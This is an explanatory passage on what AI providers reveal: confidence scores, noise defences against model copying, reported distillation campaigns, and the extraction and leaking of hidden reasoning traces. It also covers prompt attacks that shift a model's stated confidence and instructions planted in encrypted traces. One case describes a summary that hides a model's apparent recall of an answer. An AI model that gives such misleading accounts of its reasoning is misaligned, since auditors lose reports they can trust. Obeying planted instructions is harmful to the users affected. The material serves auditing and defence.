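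How much a provider gains from limiting confidence scores depends on the risk it wants to reduce. Limiting scores didn't protect the programming skill in Nie and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues studied the recovery of training text, estimating the share of book passages that an outsider could recover from a Llama model within 2³² (about four billion) attempts. Two kinds of further training lowered this share from 20% to 0.4%, and limiting scores lowered it further to 0.03%. These are worst-case estimates from a formula, so they don't show that real attempts became less successful. Most of the estimated reduction came from training, which also left honest users' scores intact.

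Rounding is easy to apply, but Nie and colleagues did not test it, and its effect on honest users depends on how confident the model is. If a provider rounds each log-probability to one decimal place, a probability of 0.80 has its logarithm rounded from −0.22 to −0.2, and the user recovers 0.82, which would seldom matter. But the logarithms of 0.96 and 0.999 both round to 0, so the user would see a probability of 1 for each. Large instruction-tuned models often assign probabilities close to 1, so rounding could make many of their answers indistinguishable to someone deciding which to review. Rounding the probability itself to three decimal places would preserve the difference between 0.96 and 0.999. It would erase differences among very unlikely tokens, but few customers need those differences.

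A provider could instead return one calibrated number per answer. It would compute the number from token probabilities or a probe, calibrate it on questions with known answers, and keep the underlying scores private. Someone trying to copy the model would then get one number from a 500-token answer, instead of the 10,000 that a top-20 limit allows. This would also be the easiest format for ordinary users, who want to know how likely the answer is to be right.

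Customers would have to trust the provider's choice of questions, though, and calibration often doesn't carry over between tasks. They could recalibrate the score on their own graded answers, but they couldn't use it to find the doubtful word in a long answer. The provider would also have to refit the score for each new model.

A single number can also reveal more about the training data than it seems to. Jawad and colleagues tested a simple method that uses only a text's average log-probability. On the second collection of clinical notes, it had an AUROC of 0.82 for the billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.87 for their own method, which compares individual tokens. A provider should therefore not return average probabilities for arbitrary text that users submit, at least if it trained the model on private records. An estimate of whether an answer is correct would probably reveal less,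 but that needs separate testing.

### Adding noise to the scores

The defence in *Caliber* adds random noise to the scores, but only for accounts that the provider suspects of copying its model. The same amount of noise can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, because their logits differ in scale. The method therefore measures the noise relative to S, the median gap between a model's two highest logits on a set of test questions. If σ² is the variance of the noise, its relative strength is

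v = σ² / S²

For a two-option question with a typical gap, the noise would reverse the order of the options in about 24% of requests at v = 1 and in fewer than one in a thousand at v = 0.05.

The provider runs the test questions through the model, fits a curve relating the noise level v to accuracy, and chooses the noise level that produces the accuracy it wants. In tests on eight language models, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.4% on average.

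If the noise is different each time, an outsider can send the same request repeatedly and average the results. Averaging M independent responses divides the variance by M, and no other way of combining them guarantees a smaller error. To bring the noise down to a usable strength v_use, the outsider needs

M ≥ v / v_use

With v = 1 and v_use = 0.05, each input takes at least 20 requests. A job that would have taken 100,000 requests would then take at least two million, which is more expensive and easier for the provider to notice.

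This bound applies to recovering the original scores for one input. It doesn't limit how well someone can copy the model, because a copy learns from many inputs and some of the noise cancels out across them. In the image classifier experiment, even without repeated requests, training recovered about 40% of the accuracy that the copy lost to the strongest noise. With 16 requests per image, the copy's accuracy came within 0.1 percentage points of its level without noise. The provider can prevent averaging over repeated requests by always using the same noise for the same input, but an outsider can still average over nearly identical inputs.

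The results for language models show the downside of this protection. The researchers trained three smaller Qwen models on a larger Qwen model's answer scores for about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows each smaller model's improvement, in percentage points, at increasing levels of noise.

| Accuracy the suspected account gets | 0.5B copy | 1.5B copy | 3B copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0% (no noise) | +7.0 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
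| 68.2% | +4.8 | +2.7 | +3.7 |
| 61.2% | +4.2 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 53.1% | +2.3 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

Mild noise had almost no effect on the two larger copies. Only the strongest setting removed their gains, and it gave the suspected account 19 more wrong answers per hundred questions. The smaller differences between rows could be due to chance.

If the provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer would get the same wrong answers. The researchers argue that a provider can suspect accounts more freely when the penalty is noise instead of a ban, but this could put many honest customers at risk. Suppose 10 of 10,000 customers are copying the model, and the provider's detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the others. About 100 of the 109 flagged accounts would then belong to honest customers. Those who rely on the scores would suffer first, because noise changes the scores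 long before it changes the top answer. A banned customer can appeal, but one who gets plausible answers with false scores may not know anything is wrong. *Caliber* recommends offering an appeal process, checking for unfair flagging, and adding no noise in safety-critical uses.

So far, the method also covers only classification and multiple-choice questions. In free text, noise at one token changes everything the model writes afterwards, so the errors could build up. If the API returns no scores, the provider can apply the defence only by making some of the answers wrong.

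### What customers lose when providers withhold scores

Without logprobs, a customer loses an estimate of confidence that doesn't depend on the model's own statement. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using logprobs as a simple confidence signal for classification labels, but getting an empty list whenever the model had to follow a fixed output format. Customers without logprobs can still use the text-only methods compared earlier: asking the model to state its confidence as a number, sampling repeatedly, or scoring the text with a small open model.

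Outsiders also lose ways to check a provider that withholds these scores. The log-probability tracking described earlier, which detects unannounced changes to a model, needs them. So do comparisons of a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities, which is one reason most fidelity studies use open models. Scores that might expose private training data could also help a patient or publisher show that a company had used their text without permission. Liu and colleagues ran their audits on open models, where they could control how many probabilities were visible. Nobody outside the company could run the same audit on a model that returns only text.

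For a general chat service, withholding every score seems hard to justify, because honest customers immediately lose a useful signal while a determined copier can still collect the text. A reasonable default would be to show the probability of each generated token and a few alternatives, but no scores for text that users supply. The provider could give approved auditors fuller access under a contract, with a limit on requests.

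For a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own records, a single calibrated confidence score, tested for what it reveals about the training data, would be a better choice than raw scores. The model probably has few outside users who need raw scores, and a leak could harm the hospital's patients. The hospital should also test whether the model repeats its records in ordinary text, since hiding the scores doesn't prevent that.

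## Protecting reasoning text, and protecting reports from tampering

A provider that limits or blurs its scores still has to decide whether to show the reasoning trace, which is usually the fullest record of what a reasoning model's answer depended on. In Young's planted-hint study, traces mentioned the hint far more often than final answers did. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model sometimes writes a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, so some of the computation behind that answer is missing from the trace.

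A detailed reasoning trace helps an auditor, but it also helps someone copy the model. If a model solves a problem about vectors and answers −1/3, a student model (one trained to imitate it) learns almost nothing from the answer alone, but the trace shows how to set up the equations, solve them and check the result. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on traces transferred much of a model's reasoning ability and worked far better than training on final answers.

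Traces can also contain things nobody meant to publish, such as the operator's hidden instructions, a customer's record, or a password the model needs for a task. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describe a recurring case in which a user asks an agent to remove the personal details from a conversation. The model lists those details in its reasoning to work out what to remove, so they remain in the trace after they are gone from the visible text. About 9% of the sensitive items the researchers found in real users' traces appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

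### Why providers show summaries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return readable traces from their reasoning models, though customers can often get a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, gives two reasons for protecting the full text. It can reveal information the model withheld from its answer, and it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

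OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, also presents copying as a safety issue. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that OpenAI is worried about passing on skills useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The companies also have a commercial interest, since copying lets a competitor acquire a capability in a fraction of the time and cost.

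The most detailed public account of such copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier to three Chinese labs. The labs used so many fraudulent accounts that each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so per-account limits would have done little to stop them. DeepSeek collected more than 150,000 exchanges, including written-out reasoning to use as training data. Moonshot AI collected more than 3.4 million and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax collected more than 13 million, aimed at coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

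Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It describes this evidence but doesn't publish it. When TechInformed reported the accusations, none of the three labs had responded publicly. OpenAI's September account describes a campaign that began in July and targeted hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

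If Anthropic's account is right, hiding reasoning traces addresses only part of the problem. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and a copier can learn much about coding and tool use from a model's ordinary output.

### How much protection a hidden trace gives

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether hiding a model's reasoning trace prevents other models from learning its reasoning skill. They took answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces, and generated detailed reasoning to fit them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.4% on a set of competition maths problems after training on this reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone.

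That gap probably exaggerates how much skill the reconstruction transferred, because training on unsuitable material can make a model worse. In another of their tests, a Qwen model's score on the same problems fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers alone. A fairer comparison trains the student on full reasoning both times. On an exam in physics, chemistry and maths, Qwen scored 31.6% after training on reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini reasoning and 19.7% after training on real traces from the small open model the researchers had used to develop their reconstructions.

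Withholding the summary as well may add little protection. The researchers also reconstructed traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, and scored how many words the reconstructed and real traces shared. The score was 53 out of 100 with summaries and 49 without, but the researchers caution that this measure understates how much summaries improve the reasoning.

Hiding the exact trace still has some value. According to O'Shei, OpenAI found that students trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on high-level summaries. But that comparison didn't include reconstructed traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found that these sometimes worked better than real traces, because real traces contain dead ends.

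Someone copying a model can train on reconstructed reasoning traces, because any sound reasoning that leads to the right answer is useful for training. An auditor needs the original trace, because a reconstruction shows one way to get from the question to the answer but gives no evidence that the model took it, and it can't reveal that the model followed a planted hint. Hiding traces may therefore harm auditors more than a determined copier.

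### Leaks and remedies

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues disclosed that outsiders could read the encrypted reasoning traces that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned to customers. They also reported that traces in public repositories had exposed 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials.

The researchers propose that providers keep traces on their own servers and give customers only a random reference number, though this needs more storage and makes the service more complex. A provider that keeps sending encrypted traces could instead tie each one to a single user and conversation, but might then have to redesign the features that shorten long conversations or switch models. The researchers also suggest revoking traces that someone appears to be misusing, and training models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning. Developers can protect themselves by removing reasoning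 blocks from their logs before sharing them.

These measures can't make a trace completely secret, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the trace after each turn, and some already offer this option. But the model would then lose its earlier reasoning, and an auditor would have no trace to examine.

All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer reproduce their results. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the security firm Xint found another leak in OpenAI's service that these fixes had missed, which OpenAI fixed in October. O’Shei writes that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. At the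 lower rate, a million attempts would still obtain about 2,000 traces, so the provider also has to detect extraction campaigns.

Detection can also catch honest auditors. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow capability. A planted-hint test could look much the same, because it can involve thousands of nearly identical prompts, a request for reasoning and a program that grades the results. Outside auditors should arrange their access in advance, and providers should give them a way to do so.

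### What a summary leaves out

GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as its reasoning traces. The shortening matters mainly when a summary leaves out something that influenced the answer, and the little evidence available suggests that this sometimes happens.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a geometry problem from a 2025 maths competition. The summary described an orderly calculation using the law of cosines. But in the trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, the model began by calling it a known problem and giving the correct answer, 60, before any calculation. An auditor would want to know that the model may have remembered the answer, and the summary gave no sign of this. In another case, GPT-5 reasoned in fragments that were hard to follow, which a fluent summary would conceal.

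The researchers came across many unfaithful summaries without looking for them, and they give no overall rate. The recovered text may also contain errors, although its length usually matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported.

A provider could measure how often its summaries omit disclosures found in the reasoning traces, without publishing the traces. It could plant hints in a few hundred questions, find the traces that mention relying on the hint, and count how many of the matching summaries also mention it. If 70 traces mentioned it but only 35 of their summaries did, users would be missing half of the disclosures. Customers could use that rate to judge how much weight to give a summary that mentions no outside influence.

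Users also lose an early warning when providers hide reasoning. O'Shei argues that reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that users need to see it to stop the agent before it does something destructive. For example, an agent's plan to delete the wrong folder may appear in the trace several steps before the deletion. If a provider accepts the monitorability tax to get more readable reasoning but shows users only summaries, the company gets most of the benefit.

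Panfilov and colleagues conclude that, on safety grounds alone, users should probably see the full reasoning text, because many readers would notice more than a small group of safety researchers would. They suggest that providers consider eventually unlocking the traces of older models, which would presumably be less useful to competitors. They also give a counterargument, that a hidden trace lets a model consider harmful information without passing it on.

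As a compromise, the provider could run its own monitor over the full trace and answer auditors' specific questions, such as whether the model relied on a particular document. A yes-or-no answer would be of little use for training a copy of the model. Auditors would have to trust the monitor, though, so they should be able to check a sample of its answers against full traces.

Hidden traces also make tampering harder to notice. If someone plants an instruction in an encrypted trace and a developer later reuses the trace, neither the developer nor a monitor that reads only the visible conversation can see the instruction.

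### Text that changes the stated confidence

Tampering with visible text can affect a report too. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) measured how far deliberate changes to a prompt could lower a model's stated confidence. The largest average drop was about 30 percentage points, in Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o's average drops were smaller, at 4.8 and 6.6 points for two kinds of change, but these averages include many answers whose confidence didn't fall. Among the 38% to 47% of answers where it did, the average drop was 11 to 12 points, enough to take an answer from 90% confidence to below an 80% threshold.

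Prompt changes that weren't aimed at confidence lowered it by at most 5%, so ordinary mistakes in a prompt are a smaller concern. Averaging the stated figures from several samples didn't prevent the drops, and most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse. The altered prompts often changed the answer as well, so some of the lower confidence figures may have been justified. The study used older models, and current ones may respond differently.

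Added text can also raise confidence. A few of the prompts containing random words raised it by about a point on average. As described earlier, moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's produces larger increases without an attack.

Whether raising or lowering a model's stated confidence does more harm depends on how a system uses the number. Suppose an insurer's software automatically pays a claim when a model states at least 90% confidence that the policy covers it. A dishonest claimant could benefit by adding text to an invoice to raise that figure. If the software sends low-confidence claims to human reviewers, someone could overwhelm the reviewers by lowering the figure on many claims.

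For high-stakes decisions, a builder should compute confidence from signals that the prompt controls less directly, such as a probe on the activations or agreement between samples. An invoice can contain an instruction to write "99%", but that instruction can't set a probe's output in the same way. Misleading text can still affect these signals. Samples share the same prompt, so it can push all of them towards the same wrong answer. Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, and Obadinma and Zhu cite earlier attacks on confidence derived from those probabilities.

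The builder therefore also needs a check that doesn't involve reading the untrusted text. In the insurer's case, the first model could copy the date, item and amount from the invoice into fixed fields. The software would compare the amount with a price list, and a second model would assess the claim using only the policy and those fields. If the first model reported 99% confidence and the second reported 60%, a person would review the claim. These checks would not catch an invoice for a repair that never happened, so the insurer would have to confirm the repair with the repair shop.

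The insurer also shouldn't show claimants the exact score, because someone who can resubmit a claim and see the new score each time can learn which wording raises it.

### Who might receive what

The levels of access below would suit a general commercial service. A service that handles medical records would need tighter limits on what developers and auditors can keep.

| Recipient | What they might receive | Benefit | Risk |
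|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The answer, a broad confidence level, the sources used and a short summary of the reasoning | Can decide whether to check the answer | May trust a summary that leaves out the real cause |
| Developer | A calibrated score, probabilities for the generated tokens, a fuller summary and alerts from a monitor that reads the whole trace | Can set thresholds and stop a failing agent | Could collect material for a copy, or leak personal data through shared logs |
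| Auditor | Full traces for an agreed set of cases, in a controlled environment, with permission to plant hints and edit inputs | Can test summaries and explanations against fuller evidence | A leak would expose private data and useful training material |
| Provider | All traces and scores, the activations and a record of who used them | Can investigate incidents and detect tampering or copying | A breach or misuse by staff would expose everything, and outsiders can't verify the provider's claims without an auditor |
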